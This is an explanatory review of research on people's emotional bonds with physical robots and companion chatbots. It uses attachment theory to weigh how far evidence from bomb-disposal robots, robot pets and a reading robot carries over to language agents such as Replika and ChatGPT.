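# What attachment to physical robots predicts about attachment to language agents

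## What do researchers mean by attachment to a machine?

For more than two decades, researchers have described people's lasting emotional ties to machines, including vacuum cleaners, robot pets, military robots and, more recently, chatbots. They usually call these ties "attachment", a term borrowed from the psychology of infancy. For *The Quiet Professional* (2013), Carpenter interviewed Brady, an American bomb-disposal operator whose team had named its robot Elly. He coaxed the robot aloud while he worked its controls, washed it down after incidents and thought of it as "part of the family, almost". In February 2026, OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, one of the models behind its chatbot ChatGPT. A woman told the BBC that the "death" of her AI husband, Barry, had left her in tears (Small, *OpenAI Just Killed the ChatGPT Model*, 2026).

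Showing that these two people had the same kind of tie requires a definition that someone can check against behaviour. Both used words from family life, but people use such words loosely. The 23 operators in Carpenter's study overwhelmingly described their robots as tools, and one who admitted to "a sense of loss" when a robot blew up said it was nowhere near as bad as a friend being wounded.

### The four functions of attachment

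Attachment theory began with the British psychiatrist John Bowlby, who wanted to explain why a young child should be "so distressed by the loss of his mother" (quoted in Belsky and Cassidy, 1994). Learning theorists of the time held that infants come to want their mothers because mothers feed them and relieve their discomfort. Bowlby proposed that infants have a separate behavioural system for staying near a protector, which evolved because infants who stayed near one were more likely to survive. In *A Procedure for Classifying Attachments and Affective Social Bonds in Human–Robot Dyads*, Khan and Blagrove (2026) describe this system as a homeostatic controller, which works like a thermostat. A child keeps track of whether the protector is available. When pain, tiredness, illness, alarm or the protector's absence pushes the child's sense of security below a certain level, the child seeks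 the protector out, and goes back to exploring once security returns.

The psychologist Mary Ainsworth gathered the first systematic evidence for attachment theory by watching infants and mothers at home and in the laboratory. Later researchers reduced the theory to four functions, and most careful writing about machines uses them. Seeking closeness is wanting to stay near the attachment figure or in touch with it. The figure is a safe haven if the person turns to it for comfort when distressed, and a secure base if its availability gives the person the confidence to explore and take risks, as when a toddler crosses a playground and glances back at a parent. Separation distress is the protest, longing or grief when the figure becomes unavailable.

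"Function" is a slightly loose word for all four, because safe haven and secure base describe what the figure provides, while seeking closeness and separation distress describe what the attached person does. In *An Attachment Framework for Human-Robot Interaction*, Rabb, Law and colleagues treat the behaviours as the evidence that a bond has formed. Behaviour is also easier to observe than what the figure provides, which may be why there is much more material on people missing their machines than on machines giving people the confidence to do something difficult.

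Many close ties show some of these features without being attachments. Ainsworth's *Attachments Beyond Infancy* (1989) defines a wider class, the affectional bond, as a fairly long-lasting tie to a partner who matters as an individual nobody else can replace. The person wants to stay close to the partner, enjoys reunions, is distressed by unexplained separations and would grieve a permanent loss. An attachment is an affectional bond in which the person also gets security and comfort from the partner and can use the partner as a base from which to do other things. Because some attachments are insecure, Ainsworth requires only that the person seek a closeness that would bring security if found.

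Her example of the difference is a mother and her baby. The baby is attached to the mother. The mother has a bond to the baby, but she does not normally rely on the baby for her own security, so her bond belongs to a caregiving system. The distinction matters for machines because some appear to need looking after. Brady's coaxing and washing look more like caregiving than comfort-seeking. The woman who lost Barry reported grief, but grief is a mark of every affectional bond, not only attachment. Neither story includes the facts needed to tell attachment from caregiving, such as whom the person turned to when frightened.

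Two features of Ainsworth's account make it easier to apply to machines. She held that an attachment bond belongs to the individual, not the pair, so a researcher can test for one without first deciding whether the machine feels anything. The attachment figure also may not need a body. Rabb and colleagues review research on believers who keep close to God through prayer, find comfort in God during illness and draw confidence from God's presence. Psychologists disagree about what to call these relationships. Khan and Blagrove cite the psychologist Pehr Granqvist and his colleagues for the view that such relationships meet the criteria for attachment, while Rabb and colleagues quote the same group advising the more cautious term "attachment-like".

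### Would an identical replacement do?

The requirement that the partner be irreplaceable is called selectivity, and studies of machines leave it untested more often than any other part of the definition. To test it, a researcher must offer an equally capable alternative. Khan and Blagrove suggest giving a person up to four versions of an agent: the original with its shared history, the original with that history wiped, a matching unit that has received the history, and a matching unit without it. A person with a selective bond should prefer the original even to the duplicate with the same history. Biologists cannot run this experiment on animals because they cannot make two animals identical or transfer one animal's past to another.

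The test is clearer for robots than for chatbots because a robot's body identifies the original. If a company runs the same chatbot with the same stored conversations on a different server, the user would notice nothing, and it is hard to say what the original would be. A researcher therefore has to specify whether the preference is for a model, a character or a shared past. After users protested at the first removal of GPT-4o in 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote about the attachment some people have to "specific AI models", in a post quoted in Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*. All of those users were talking to the same model. A preference for its manner over its successor's could equally reflect a bond with one particular partner or a taste for a certain kind of conversation.

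Researchers dispute whether any tie to a machine meets all the criteria for attachment. "Bond" is therefore a better neutral word for a lasting emotional tie, while "attachment" in the strict sense is reserved for a bond in which a particular figure serves the four functions.

### Related ideas that are easy to mistake for attachment

Much of the confusion comes from a second, older use of the word in design. Rabb and colleagues trace it to the design theorist Donald Norman, who treated attachment to an object as roughly the sum of a person's good experiences with it, which is closer to liking. Khan and Blagrove describe an experiment in which sixteen people heard two robot speeches of under three minutes each and then rated the sentence "I felt a bond with the Robot while it was speaking". The answers may be sincere, but a few minutes of listening cannot show that a bond lasts, or that the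 listener would have minded if another robot had taken its place.

Frequent use is also a poor sign of attachment. Even infants, the original case, do not reliably attach to the adult who does most of the feeding and changing. The same seems to hold for chatbots. According to Axios' *AI companions are filling the human connection gaps* (2026), nearly 80% of 18- to 34-year-olds in a US and UK survey had some experience with chatbots for companionship. Under 10% of those aged 25 to 34 said they felt an emotional bond or attachment to an AI system, and no other age group had a higher rate.

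Anthropomorphism means attributing human thoughts, feelings or intentions to something that is not human. It may help a bond to form, but people can do it without forming one, as most do when they swear at a printer. Owners of robot vacuum cleaners give them names and genders, but Khan and Blagrove conclude that people use such language too readily for it to count as evidence. People can also form a bond with a machine without believing it has a human mind. For *Digital Companionship*, Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) surveyed 202 heavy users of ChatGPT and of Replika, an app that offers an artificial friend or partner, and interviewed 30. Some described deep emotional ties while denying that the chatbot had "real" human qualities such as sentience.

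Social presence is the feeling, during an interaction, of being with another social being. A visitor may feel strongly that a museum robot is somebody, yet never think of it again after leaving. Physical presence means that the machine is in the room rather than only on a screen. A machine can have either kind of presence without the other.

Psychologists call a one-sided tie to a celebrity or a fictional character parasocial. Writers often extend the term to chatbots, but it fits awkwardly because a chatbot responds to the person typing. De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, treats this reciprocity as one of the main differences between a companion chatbot and a celebrity. Reciprocity in his sense requires only that the replies depend on what the user has said, whether or not the chatbot experiences anything.

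Emotional dependence is perhaps the hardest concept to separate from attachment. Ainsworth (1969), in *Object Relations, Dependency, and Attachment*, argued that a dependent person seeks help, attention or approval from whoever will give it, whereas an attachment is to a specific individual and outlasts the situation that prompted it. A lonely man who would be equally content with any program he could talk to is dependent rather than attached. Addiction concerns control over use. A gambler who cannot stop will move to the next slot machine when one breaks down, whereas an attached person would not readily accept a substitute. A heavy chatbot user may be dependent, addicted and attached at once, and researchers cannot separate the three by counting hours online.

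### Robots, language agents and companion apps

A physical robot is a machine with a body that moves or acts in the same space as the person, whether or not it talks. Elly and a robot vacuum cleaner are both examples. A language agent has no physical body, and people talk with it by text or voice. It runs on a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to produce fluent replies. A robot that speaks using such a model still counts as a physical robot and combines the abilities of both.

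| | Physical robot | Language agent |
|---|---|---|
| Touch | Possible; some robots invite stroking or holding | None; it can only describe touch |
| Movement | Acts on objects in the person's surroundings | No movement in the room, though some have an animated figure on a screen |
| Free conversation | Absent in many models | Its main ability |
| Memory of the person | Often little or none | Within a conversation, and across conversations where the product stores them |
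| Copying | A maker can copy the software, but each body has its own wear and repairs | A company can run any number of identical copies |
| Remote change | Only through a network connection, and the body stays with the owner | A company can alter or withdraw it for every user at once |

The last row may be as important as the first. *"Death" of a Chatbot (2026)* describes AI companions as precarious attachment figures because an update can change their personality and a company can remove features or close the whole service. OpenAI restored GPT-4o once after paying users complained, but later set a final date for withdrawing it from ChatGPT (OpenAI, 2026). A physical robot at least stays with its owner if its maker stops supporting it.

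A companion app is a language agent that a company sells for an ongoing personal relationship. Replika is the best-known example. Manoli and colleagues list the features that such an app adds to plain conversation. Users can choose its name and appearance, make it a friend or a romantic partner, talk to it in voice calls, rely on it to remember earlier conversations, and keep several characters at once. A general assistant such as ChatGPT comes without most of this framing. But the label is a poor guide to how people use the product. In earlier studies that Manoli and colleagues review, around a fifth of ChatGPT users treated it as a social and emotional companion, and about a tenth of Replika users used theirs for practical help.

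### When a bond is unhealthy

Strong attachment is not in itself a problem. Ainsworth argued in 1969 that attachments occur at every age and do not imply helplessness. Grief after a loss is part of an affectional bond, so the woman's tears over Barry are weak evidence that anything was wrong. It is better to judge a bond by its consequences, and to call it an unhealthy attachment if it comes with loss of control over use, withdrawal from other people, or lasting distress or harm. "Attachment" here has its everyday sense, since a bond can do harm without ever serving as a secure base.

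"Goes with" is deliberately weak, because someone who talks to a companion app every night and sees no friends may have lost the friends first. De Freitas uses a somewhat different idea, dysfunctional attachment, in which a figure's inconsistent support leaves the person anxious about the relationship and constantly seeking reassurance. Someone could relate to a machine this way long before any of the consequences appear, or without them ever appearing. How often bonds with machines do harm is an empirical question. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions (2025)* allows for both substantial benefit and profound harm, and describes its own mapping of causes and effects as speculative.

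### What a prediction from robots to language agents requires

Suppose a robot seal calms the residents of a care home, and someone predicts that a companion app will calm them too. The seal is evidence for this only if the same cause is at work in both machines. If residents are calmed by holding and stroking the seal, the result has no bearing on an app, which they can't stroke. But if they are calmed because the seal reacts to whatever they do, an app might calm them too, since it also reacts.

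The response to the robot also has to be of the same kind as the response being predicted. Residents who would be just as calm with any other robot seal have found a source of comfort, but their calm doesn't predict whether app users will mourn a particular companion. Studies of withdrawal have a similar problem. Khan and Blagrove point out that an agent that stops responding is also a broken machine, so distress at losing a partner can look exactly like irritation at a faulty tool.

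Studies also differ in what they measure. In one study, care-home residents shared two robot seals, and the levels of stress hormones in their urine improved over the first month, but there was no control group. A later randomised trial compared the working robot with the same robot with its robotic features switched off. The researchers recorded behaviour, mood and quality of life, but not hormones, so the two studies do not quite confirm each other. Both are even harder to compare with the evidence on companion apps, which consists largely of interviews, ratings of closeness and posts on internet forums.

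Measures of attachment that share a name are not necessarily comparable. Khan and Blagrove found two questionnaires called the AI Attachment Scale whose items group into quite different factors. They also report on a review of thirty studies of attachment to robots. All thirty used subjective measures, and sixteen lasted less than a day. Some research uses "attachment" to mean a trait of the person. *Attachment Styles and AI Chatbot Interactions Among College Students (2026)* uses the usual two dimensions for adults, anxiety about rejection and avoidance of intimacy, and a student may score high on both without being attached to any chatbot.

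The people studied differ too. The military gave Carpenter's operators their robots, whereas Replika's users went looking for a companion, and Manoli and colleagues recruited only people who spent more than three hours a week with their chatbot. If one group turns out to be more strongly bonded than another, the reason may be that the people already differed before they used the machines.

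## How do people bond with robots at work and at home?

The operators in Carpenter's study did not choose their robots, so a wish for company cannot explain why they had them. The robots were remote-controlled vehicles with cameras and a claw. They could not talk, and their makers had not tried to make them likeable, so their design doesn't explain much either. If operators bonded even with these robots, conversation is not necessary for a bond. But the evidence that they did is weaker than news reports made it seem.

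### Bomb-disposal robots

Carpenter interviewed 23 serving and former US military personnel for about an hour each. She asked them, among other things, how they felt about the robot they had worked with longest. They called the robots tools, but many gave them names, genders and personalities, and they did not talk this way about their other everyday equipment. Her advertisements for participants mentioned research on robots, which may have attracted people with a good story to tell about one.

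Much of the naming was a team activity. Connor, an Army sergeant, said his team had named every robot it used, mainly to be funny and keep morale up. Towards the end of their tour, the crew slept in their truck five or six nights a week with the robot in the centre aisle, and the most junior man called it Danielle so that he would have "a woman to cuddle with at night". An explosion later destroyed Danielle, and the team needed a replacement. The team voted on its robots' names, usually choosing those of film stars and musicians. The naming shows affection, but hardly a preference for one irreplaceable robot. Jed, a Navy team leader, remembered pranksters naming the robots on a young team, while on an older team the subject never came up. Naming may therefore depend as much on the team as on anyone's feelings for the machine.

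Jed, a robot operator, was angry when a robot blew up, partly because he was now "one step closer to having to get out of the truck". He was also "a little melancholy" about a machine that had "given its life", and glad that the explosion had hit the robot and not the crew. Another operator, Aaron, said that if his team felt anything towards the robots, it was anger and frustration, because the robots lost their radio link or started spinning in circles. Anger at losing a robot is poor evidence of a bond, since operators were also angry with robots that only malfunctioned. Jed's melancholy is better evidence, though he described it as slight.

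Press coverage emphasized the mourning more. In PBS NewsHour's *Empathy for military robots could affect outcomes on the battlefield* (2013), Carpenter recalled operators who said they had held a funeral for a robot. University of Washington Magazine reprinted an anonymous Reddit comment that described a burial with medals and a 21-gun salute. Operators also joked about dead robots. After one explosion, someone put up a sign at the base with the operator's name and the question "Why did you kill me?" A funeral for a robot might express real grief, but it might equally be a joke of this kind.

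Some of these operators reportedly refused an identical replacement and wanted their own robot repaired, as some owners of Sony's robot dog AIBO did. Khan and Blagrove credit this to Carpenter's 2016 book and note that it rests on what operators recalled in interviews. The findings on robots in her 2013 dissertation contain no such refusal. The nearest case is Brady, the man who coaxed Elly, who said he would not really miss a specific robot "because we had extra robots". He did mind having to "learn a whole new robot", since the controls on one are looser or tighter than on another. An operator who has spent four months learning one robot's quirks has a practical reason to want it back rather than get another of the same model, so even a real refusal might reflect skill rather than a bond.

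Operators also told Carpenter that danger to the robot did not affect their decisions. One of them, Rashad, said they used robots because "they're expendable". This is believable, but it is only a weak test of the bond, because the alternative Brady described was sending a person. A better test would be whether an operator holds back a favourite robot when doing so would only take more time, but Carpenter did not observe missions. She was still worried, and told University of Washington Magazine, "If you feel emotionally attached to something, it will affect your decision-making." She was warning partly about the more lifelike robots then in development, and her interviews had not found such an effect.

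Many operators described the robot as an extension of themselves, and some claimed to recognise a colleague from the way his robot moved. Carpenter told the magazine that an operator can feel responsible when the robot fails, because the team leader may then have to put on the bomb suit and walk to the device. Some of the distress at losing a robot may therefore be guilt or fear for a colleague rather than attachment to the robot.

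### Vacuum cleaners

Owners of the Roomba, a disc-shaped robot vacuum cleaner, behave in some of the same ways, even though their lives don't depend on it. Sung and colleagues interviewed owners for a study published in 2007. They had owned their Roombas for ten months on average, according to Khan and Blagrove, and just over two-thirds had named theirs, according to Carpenter's review of the research.

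Sung and colleagues also followed 30 households with a Roomba for six months. *The robot that stayed* (Zhao and McEwen, 2025) describes how these families changed their cleaning habits, attributed the robot's "antics" to its personality, and picked up clutter to help it. They may have tidied out of kindness, or because a Roomba cleans better on a clear floor. Neither study offered owners a different Roomba or took theirs away, so the owners may have been fond of Roombas in general rather than their own in particular.

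Neither speech nor a design that imitates a person or a pet can have caused what these owners felt. Conversation could still strengthen attachment to a machine that is capable of it. The likely causes in the military case, such as months of maintenance and a machine that takes the blast in one's place, have no obvious counterpart in a chatbot. So although the bomb-disposal robots show that people can bond with a machine that never answers, they are a poor guide to how strongly people will bond with a machine that converses.

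### A reading robot, four years later

Zhao and McEwen have the longest record of a robot in family homes. In 2021 they spent 180 days studying 20 Toronto-area families, each with a child aged three to six and a Luka, a small owl-shaped robot that recognises picture books and reads them aloud. In the spring of 2025 they interviewed 19 of the families again, for 60 to 90 minutes each and mostly at home. The children were now between seven and ten and no longer needed its lessons, yet 18 of the 19 families still had the robot. The other family had given theirs to a cousin's child.

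Twelve families described some emotional tie to the robot. Eight children said it was like a friend or part of the family, and ten speculated that it had feelings or got lonely, though usually with a sheepish laugh. One nine-year-old, Ethan, cried "He's dead! We killed him!" when the battery ran down, and was relieved when it restarted. Ella, who was eight and afraid of the dark, took the robot to her room at night because it made her feel "like someone's there". Her case is the most relevant to attachment in the strict sense because she sought the robot out when she was frightened, as a child would seek a safe haven. But this is one mother's account of one child, and a night light or an audiobook might have comforted her as much.

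Families also had reasons to keep Luka that require no bond with it. Eleven valued it as a keepsake or symbol, and parents compared it to a baby book or a favourite blanket. Fourteen had worked it into household routines, including younger siblings' play. Zhao and McEwen explain this with domestication theory, which describes how a household gives a new technology a place in the home, a part in its routines and eventually a meaning beyond its original purpose. A parent who keeps the robot because it recalls a child learning to read may be attached mainly to the memory.

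Most families kept the robot, but by their own estimates, use dropped sharply after the first year and settled at a low level by the third and fourth. The researchers had usage logs in 2021 but none for the follow-up. They also asked directly whether the robot had a name, how people felt about it and why they had kept it, which encourages fond answers from people who still have it. It is hard to know how surprising 18 out of 19 is without a count of how many other expensive toys from 2021 were still in the same homes.

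It isn't clear how the families got the robot. Zhao and McEwen write that each family had recently bought it, but Zhao (2025), in *One child called the robot "my little brother"*, writes that the team "placed" it in their homes. This matters because buyers are likely to be keener from the start, and people are slow to throw out something they paid for.

Shorter studies of other reading robots suggest that use depends heavily on the family's circumstances. For *Understanding Factors that Shape Children's Long Term Engagement* (2022), Cagiltay, White and colleagues put a robot into 14 homes with children aged 10 to 12 for four weeks of summer. Holidays, family visits, other activities, parents' involvement and the children's own interests all affected how much the children used it. *Family Theories in Child-Robot Interactions* (2023) describes a one-month trial in 16 homes in which many children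 took to the robot, but some families struggled to fit it into their routines.

### Touch and calling by name

People speak affectionately even about robot vacuum cleaners, so interviews may not show how attached they are. Takada and colleagues (2024) tried to measure behaviour instead. Adapting an approach from research on pets, they used companion robots' activity logs to build an index for each owner from actions such as holding the robot and calling its name. *Exploring Emotional Connections*, a review by Mitchell and Jeon, reports that the study lasted two months and included 259 owners, 194 of them women, with an average age of about 44. The other seven home studies in the review had between 8 and 51 participants each.

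Logs improve on interviews because they don't depend on an owner's memory or wish to please the interviewer. But a log records how much an owner does with the robot, which could reflect a bond, a habit or more free time. The robot's design also affects the score, since one that prompts hugs will probably get more of them. The owners had no second robot to choose instead, and the index does not separate holding a robot for comfort from holding it because it seems to want attention. *Improving the Social Well-Being of Single Older Adults* reports interviews with five people about a robot called LOVOT. The participants often treated it like a child, and one worried about dropping it or having someone take it away. Someone like her would score as strongly attached on an index of holding, although she describes something closer to looking after a grandchild.

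Nozawa and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing for a safe haven, because they recorded touch when children had a reason to want comfort. After families had kept a robot at home for seven days, the researchers observed each mother and child separating and reuniting. They measured heart activity throughout and timed how long the child touched the robot. Children touched it significantly more during the separation. Attachment theory predicts this behaviour, which is much stronger evidence than a child saying that a robot is a friend.

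Khan and Blagrove point out that Nozawa and colleagues compared children who had a robot with children who did not, but did not offer anyone a second, matching robot. The children may therefore have wanted this robot in particular, any robot, or just something to hold while their mother was away. A week is also a short time to become attached to anything.

### Stress hormones and oxytocin

Bodily measures avoid some of the problems of relying on people's words, but they can also be hard to interpret. In the care-home study mentioned earlier, Wada and Shibata (2007) had residents share two seal robots called Paro. They tested residents' urine for stress hormones, interviewed them, filmed the public areas and mapped who spent time with whom. Residents became more sociable with one another as their stress-hormone levels improved, so the company of other residents may have helped calm them, with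 the seals giving them a reason to gather. The researchers also reported results for the group as a whole, so the study cannot show that anyone's calm depended on one particular seal.

*Higher oxytocin concentrations occur in subjects who build affiliative relationships* (Imamura, Gozu and colleagues, 2023) compared 24 female LOVOT owners, who had lived with the robot for more than two months, to 23 women who had never had one. LOVOT is a warm, wheeled robot that follows people about, asks for hugs and makes seal-like noises but does not speak. Each woman spent 15 minutes with a LOVOT in a room furnished like a living room. The researchers measured cortisol, a stress hormone, in the women's saliva and oxytocin, a hormone associated with close relationships, in their urine.

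| Measure | Owners | Non-owners |
|---|---|---|
| Average time hugging the robot | 40 seconds | 5 seconds |
| Average time stroking the robot | 358 seconds | 348 seconds |
| Average change in cortisol after contact | Fell by 37.5% | Fell by 17.1% |
| Change in oxytocin after contact | None detected | None detected |
| Average oxytocin in morning urine (pg/mL, adjusted for creatinine) | 2,289 | 1,051 |

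The fall in cortisol is the better supported of the two hormone results. In a further test with non-owners, cortisol fell after 15 minutes with the robot and did not change without it. But if women who have never encountered a LOVOT relax with one, the relaxation does not require a bond. Owners showed a larger fall, which may reflect their relationship with the robot, but their cortisol also started somewhat higher, though not significantly so, and had further to fall. Owners brought their own robots while non-owners used one supplied by the researchers, so it is unclear whether owners would have relaxed just as much with someone else's LOVOT.

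LOVOT owners had about twice as much oxytocin as non-owners, which Imamura and colleagues take as a sign that people can form close relationships with robots. They acknowledge that they have no measurements from before the owners got their robots. The difference may instead exist because women with high oxytocin are more inclined to buy a LOVOT. Owners' oxytocin also did not correlate with how long they had interacted with the robot, although one might expect a correlation if living with it had raised their levels.

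Stress is another possible explanation. Oxytocin can rise with stress as well as with affection, and the owners arrived more anxious than the non-owners. Even after their 15 minutes, the owners were more anxious than the non-owners had been before theirs. Imamura and colleagues suggest that the owners missed their robots during the wait, which would be separation distress, but the owners may simply have been more anxious people. Oxytocin also does not change consistently around robots. In an earlier experiment that Imamura and colleagues cite, ten minutes of contact with a pet-like robot lowered oxytocin in the saliva of people who did not live with one, and their pain and stress also eased. A high oxytocin reading alone therefore cannot yet identify a bond with a robot. Independent replication is also desirable because the researchers came from the cosmetics company Shiseido, LOVOT's maker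 GROOVE X and two universities.

### Novelty and the people who stay

Much of people's early enthusiasm for a robot comes from its novelty. Khan and Blagrove report that interest typically declines after the first few weeks, so novelty could explain the results from the seven days in Nozawa's study and the first month in Wada and Shibata's. Interest can also fade within minutes. Imamura and colleagues chose 15 minutes with LOVOT because people in a pilot test got bored at 20.

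A decline in excitement need not mean that a bond has ended, since people still care about friends and pets who no longer excite them. Zhao and McEwen describe a nine-week trial of a humanoid robot in a primary school, where spontaneous play became less frequent but children in the eighth week treated the robot as an ordinary member of the class. They also cite research in which eight- and nine-year-olds were most likely to see a robot as humanlike when they first met it. This tendency generally fell afterward, although it persisted in some children.

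Studying people who have had a robot for many months avoids the novelty effect, but it introduces selection bias. Owners who got bored may have sold the robot or put it away, and they are unlikely to volunteer for research on companion robots. The women in Imamura's study and the owners in Takada's had all kept theirs. Zhao and McEwen largely avoided this problem by going back to the same families and reaching 19 of the original 20, which is perhaps the best feature of their study. Carpenter's operators could not easily get rid of their robots, but she relied on their memories of particular machines, and a robot that blew up is easier to remember than one that worked without incident for a year.

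Khan and Blagrove describe a better-controlled study from 2025, in which Klumpe and colleagues compared a real dog with an AIBO over month-long phases, in varying order, and measured oxytocin in urine. They concluded that the dogs were better social companions. The design controls for the kind of person who wants a companion, but it compares a robot with an animal, not with another robot.

Another approach is to study people who already have a robot. *Engagement Is Not Transfer* (2026) randomly assigned families of autistic children either to keep using a social robot they already had or to store it out of sight for eight weeks, with measurements at the start, after four weeks and at the end. Random assignment meant that differences between the groups could not be attributed to the kind of family that acquires a robot. However, the study relied on guardians to report whether the robot had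 stayed in storage. The same design could show whether LOVOT owners' oxytocin falls when their robot is put away.

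## Do people form the same kind of bond with language agents?

Companion apps have no body to touch, but De Freitas argues that their users show all four functions of attachment. He calls the apps "hyper attachment objects" and expects them to draw out stronger attachment behaviour than most other things people become attached to. His reason is that they combine features that usually come separately, since they answer, express sympathy, agree with the user and are always available. A dog responds to its owner and does not judge, but it cannot put sympathy into words. A celebrity has a mind but does not answer. A friend can do all of this, but is not available at any hour and sometimes disagrees.

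This explains why people might become attached to an app, but the evidence on whether they do varies a good deal by function.

### The evidence for each function

As evidence that users seek closeness, De Freitas cites interviews with 14 Replika users who talked to the app every day, for minutes to hours. Some kept it open while they worked, and others talked to it at lunch or before bed. He also cites surveys in which he and his colleagues asked users how close they felt to various people and things in their lives. Replika users felt closer to their companion than to a close friend or anyone else except a family member. ChatGPT users ranked ChatGPT below every human relationship.

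Both products hold fluent conversations, so conversation alone cannot explain the difference. Replika's design may explain it, or the people who choose Replika may differ from those who choose ChatGPT. Someone who is not close to their friends could rank an app above them while feeling only moderately close to it. De Freitas made a similar point about the Reddit users whose posts he analysed in the same research. He does not know how much of their reaction comes from individual differences, such as having fewer friends offline, and he suspects that the design of the apps also contributes (Boles, 2026, *Chatbot attachment issues*). A closeness rating also does not show whom a user turns to when frightened or unwell.

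For separation distress, De Freitas relies mainly on users' grief after companies changed their chatbots, which is the best documented of the four functions.

De Freitas's evidence for a safe haven comes largely from research on loneliness. In experiments, talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness more than watching YouTube, writing a journal or talking to a task-based assistant. The main reason appeared to be that people felt heard. But talking to a human stranger helped about as much, so people can evidently get this much comfort without an attachment bond. In another study, daily texting with a randomly assigned human peer reduced loneliness more than daily texting with an AI companion. He notes that the human pairs had met briefly in person and that the chatbot may not have remembered earlier sessions.

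More relevant evidence comes from a survey of 1,060 American teenagers, 12% of whom said they used AI companions for emotional or mental health support. The figure does not show whether they seek comfort from one particular companion or from whichever app is open.

De Freitas admits that the evidence for a secure base is the weakest. In one six-week study, students who used a wellness companion came to feel more connected to their university than students who did not. In the survey of teenagers, 18% used AI companions to practise social interactions. Neither finding shows that anyone used the app as a secure base, since a shy teenager may rehearse small talk with an app without relying on it for security. Other researchers worry, conversely, that companions weaken social skills or replace human company. De Freitas replies that the two strongest studies behind this concern, a four-week randomised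 trial and a 12-month panel study, had no comparison group that went without AI.

The evidence for each function also comes from different people, which is a more basic problem. The interviewees kept the app open at work, the Reddit users grieved, the volunteers in the experiments felt less lonely, and the students felt closer to their university. Attachment in the strict sense requires one person to use one figure for all four functions, and none of these studies examined all four in the same Replika user.

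### A review of twelve studies

Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and their colleagues reached a more cautious conclusion in a 2026 review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports*. As Dolan (2026) describes in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, they compared what 12 studies had measured with strict definitions of attachment and addiction, treating physical robots and software separately. Ten of the studies were peer-reviewed and two were preprints. The reviewers accept that people form personally meaningful connections with both robots and software, but found that the studies showed neither true attachment nor a distinct behavioural addiction.

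One of the 12 was a survey of students who used Replika, in which 90% reported loneliness and 90% felt moderate to high social support from the chatbot. Attached users would probably report support, but so would satisfied callers to a helpline, so this finding doesn't establish attachment.

The detailed logs of the review's original database search did not survive, so the team later checked every included source against published records. They removed a doctoral dissertation and a healthcare survey, added a study they had overlooked, and describe the final set as non-exhaustive. Without the logs, nobody can repeat the selection or find out which studies from the first search the team rejected. Readers can still check the review's verdict on the 12 included studies by reading them, but the review is weak evidence that no study has shown attachment to a machine.

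### Four questions about a bond

Khan and Blagrove specify what a convincing study would have to include. They propose four questions about a particular person and a particular machine:

1. **Is there a tie?** It must outlast the novelty and matter to the person. The person must seek contact voluntarily and be distressed by an actual interruption.
2. **Is it selective?** The person must prefer this machine to a matched one of the same kind.
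3. **What does the machine regulate in the person's body?** For example, stress hormones might rise less, or pain might hurt less, when the machine is there.
4. **Does it provide security?** The person must seek out this machine under threat, or explore more when it is available.

Observation can show whether a tie exists, but testing for selectivity, security or bodily regulation requires a comparison. A claim of attachment requires a tie, selectivity and security. Khan and Blagrove also define an "affective social bond", which requires a tie, selectivity and bodily regulation but not security. Their term is much narrower than "bond" in the neutral sense.

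Khan and Blagrove insist on bodily measures because designers can easily produce the appearance of a special relationship. An app that remembers a user's name and history will seem like a particular individual, even though a company can copy the whole persona. Users may sincerely say they feel connected to an app designed to make them feel that way. Khan and Blagrove argue that a designer cannot so easily produce a bodily change that depends on one specific agent.

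The answers lead to one of six classifications, which Khan and Blagrove tried out on a sample of published studies.

| Classification | What the evidence establishes | Example from their sample |
|---|---|---|
| Attachment | A tie, selectivity and security | None |
| Affective social bond | A tie, selectivity and bodily regulation | None |
| Affiliative preference | A tie and selectivity | AIBO owners who paid to keep their own robot dog running |
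| Affectional tie | A tie only | Bomb-disposal operators; families with a Luka; companion-app users after an update |
| Non-specific regulation | A bodily effect that may not depend on this particular machine | LOVOT owners; care-home residents with robot seals |
| No relationship to classify | Too little to establish a tie, often because the encounter was brief | Listeners who heard two short speeches by a robot |

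Khan and Blagrove found no published study that establishes both selectivity and bodily regulation for the same person and machine. The studies with the best physiological evidence do not overlap with those with the best evidence of a lasting relationship. Even the evidence for selectivity in AIBO owners is weak, because the alternative was a newer model rather than an identical one. Khan and Blagrove did not apply their full standards here. They credited the Luka families with an affectional tie while noting that nobody had tested separation distress. Stricter standards would have rated some studies lower.

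So far, companion-app users fall into the same category as bomb-disposal operators because researchers have established similar things about both groups. The two bonds may still differ in how they feel and how strong they are. But Khan and Blagrove expect a language agent to have the same regulating effects on a person's body as a robot that nobody can touch. A robot that offers touch should differ only in the effects that depend on contact.

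### A robot owner and an app user

Suppose a woman has owned an AIBO for six years and a man has talked to the same Replika companion every night for two years. Both have a tie to their artificial companion. She strokes the robot each evening, says it matters to her and was upset when it spent a month at a repair shop. He says his Replika matters to him and was upset when an update changed how it talked.

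The woman turned down a newer AIBO and paid to have her own repaired, which is some evidence of selectivity. A proper test would offer her a second AIBO of the same model and age, with her robot's memory copied into it. The equivalent test for the man would offer him a second Replika companion with the same name, appearance and underlying model. It would need all his past conversations, because without them he might reject it simply to avoid explaining his life again. A researcher would then have to tell him that it was a copy and see whether he cared. Nobody has done this, so his selectivity is untested.

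Neither case shows whether the bond helps regulate the person's body. The woman may relax when she strokes her AIBO, but she might relax as much with any AIBO. To find out, a researcher would have to put her under stress, perhaps with a standard laboratory stress test, and compare her heart rate or cortisol when she has her own robot, a matching robot and no robot. The same experiment would work for the man with an app on his phone. He says that he feels less lonely after a conversation, but his reported mood doesn't measure bodily regulation.

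When the man wakes at three in the morning, worried and unable to sleep, he opens the app. He seems to be using it as a safe haven. Khan and Blagrove would still record security as "not tested", because they define a safe haven as one particular figure, and nobody has shown that he prefers this companion to an equivalent one. Nobody has observed whether the woman goes to her AIBO when she is frightened.

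Her relationship therefore counts as an affiliative preference and his as an affectional tie, although his behaviour looks more like attachment. She is also credited with a preference because somebody offered her a replacement. Khan and Blagrove say that their categories do not measure the strength of a relationship, and this example shows why the categories should not be read as a ranking.

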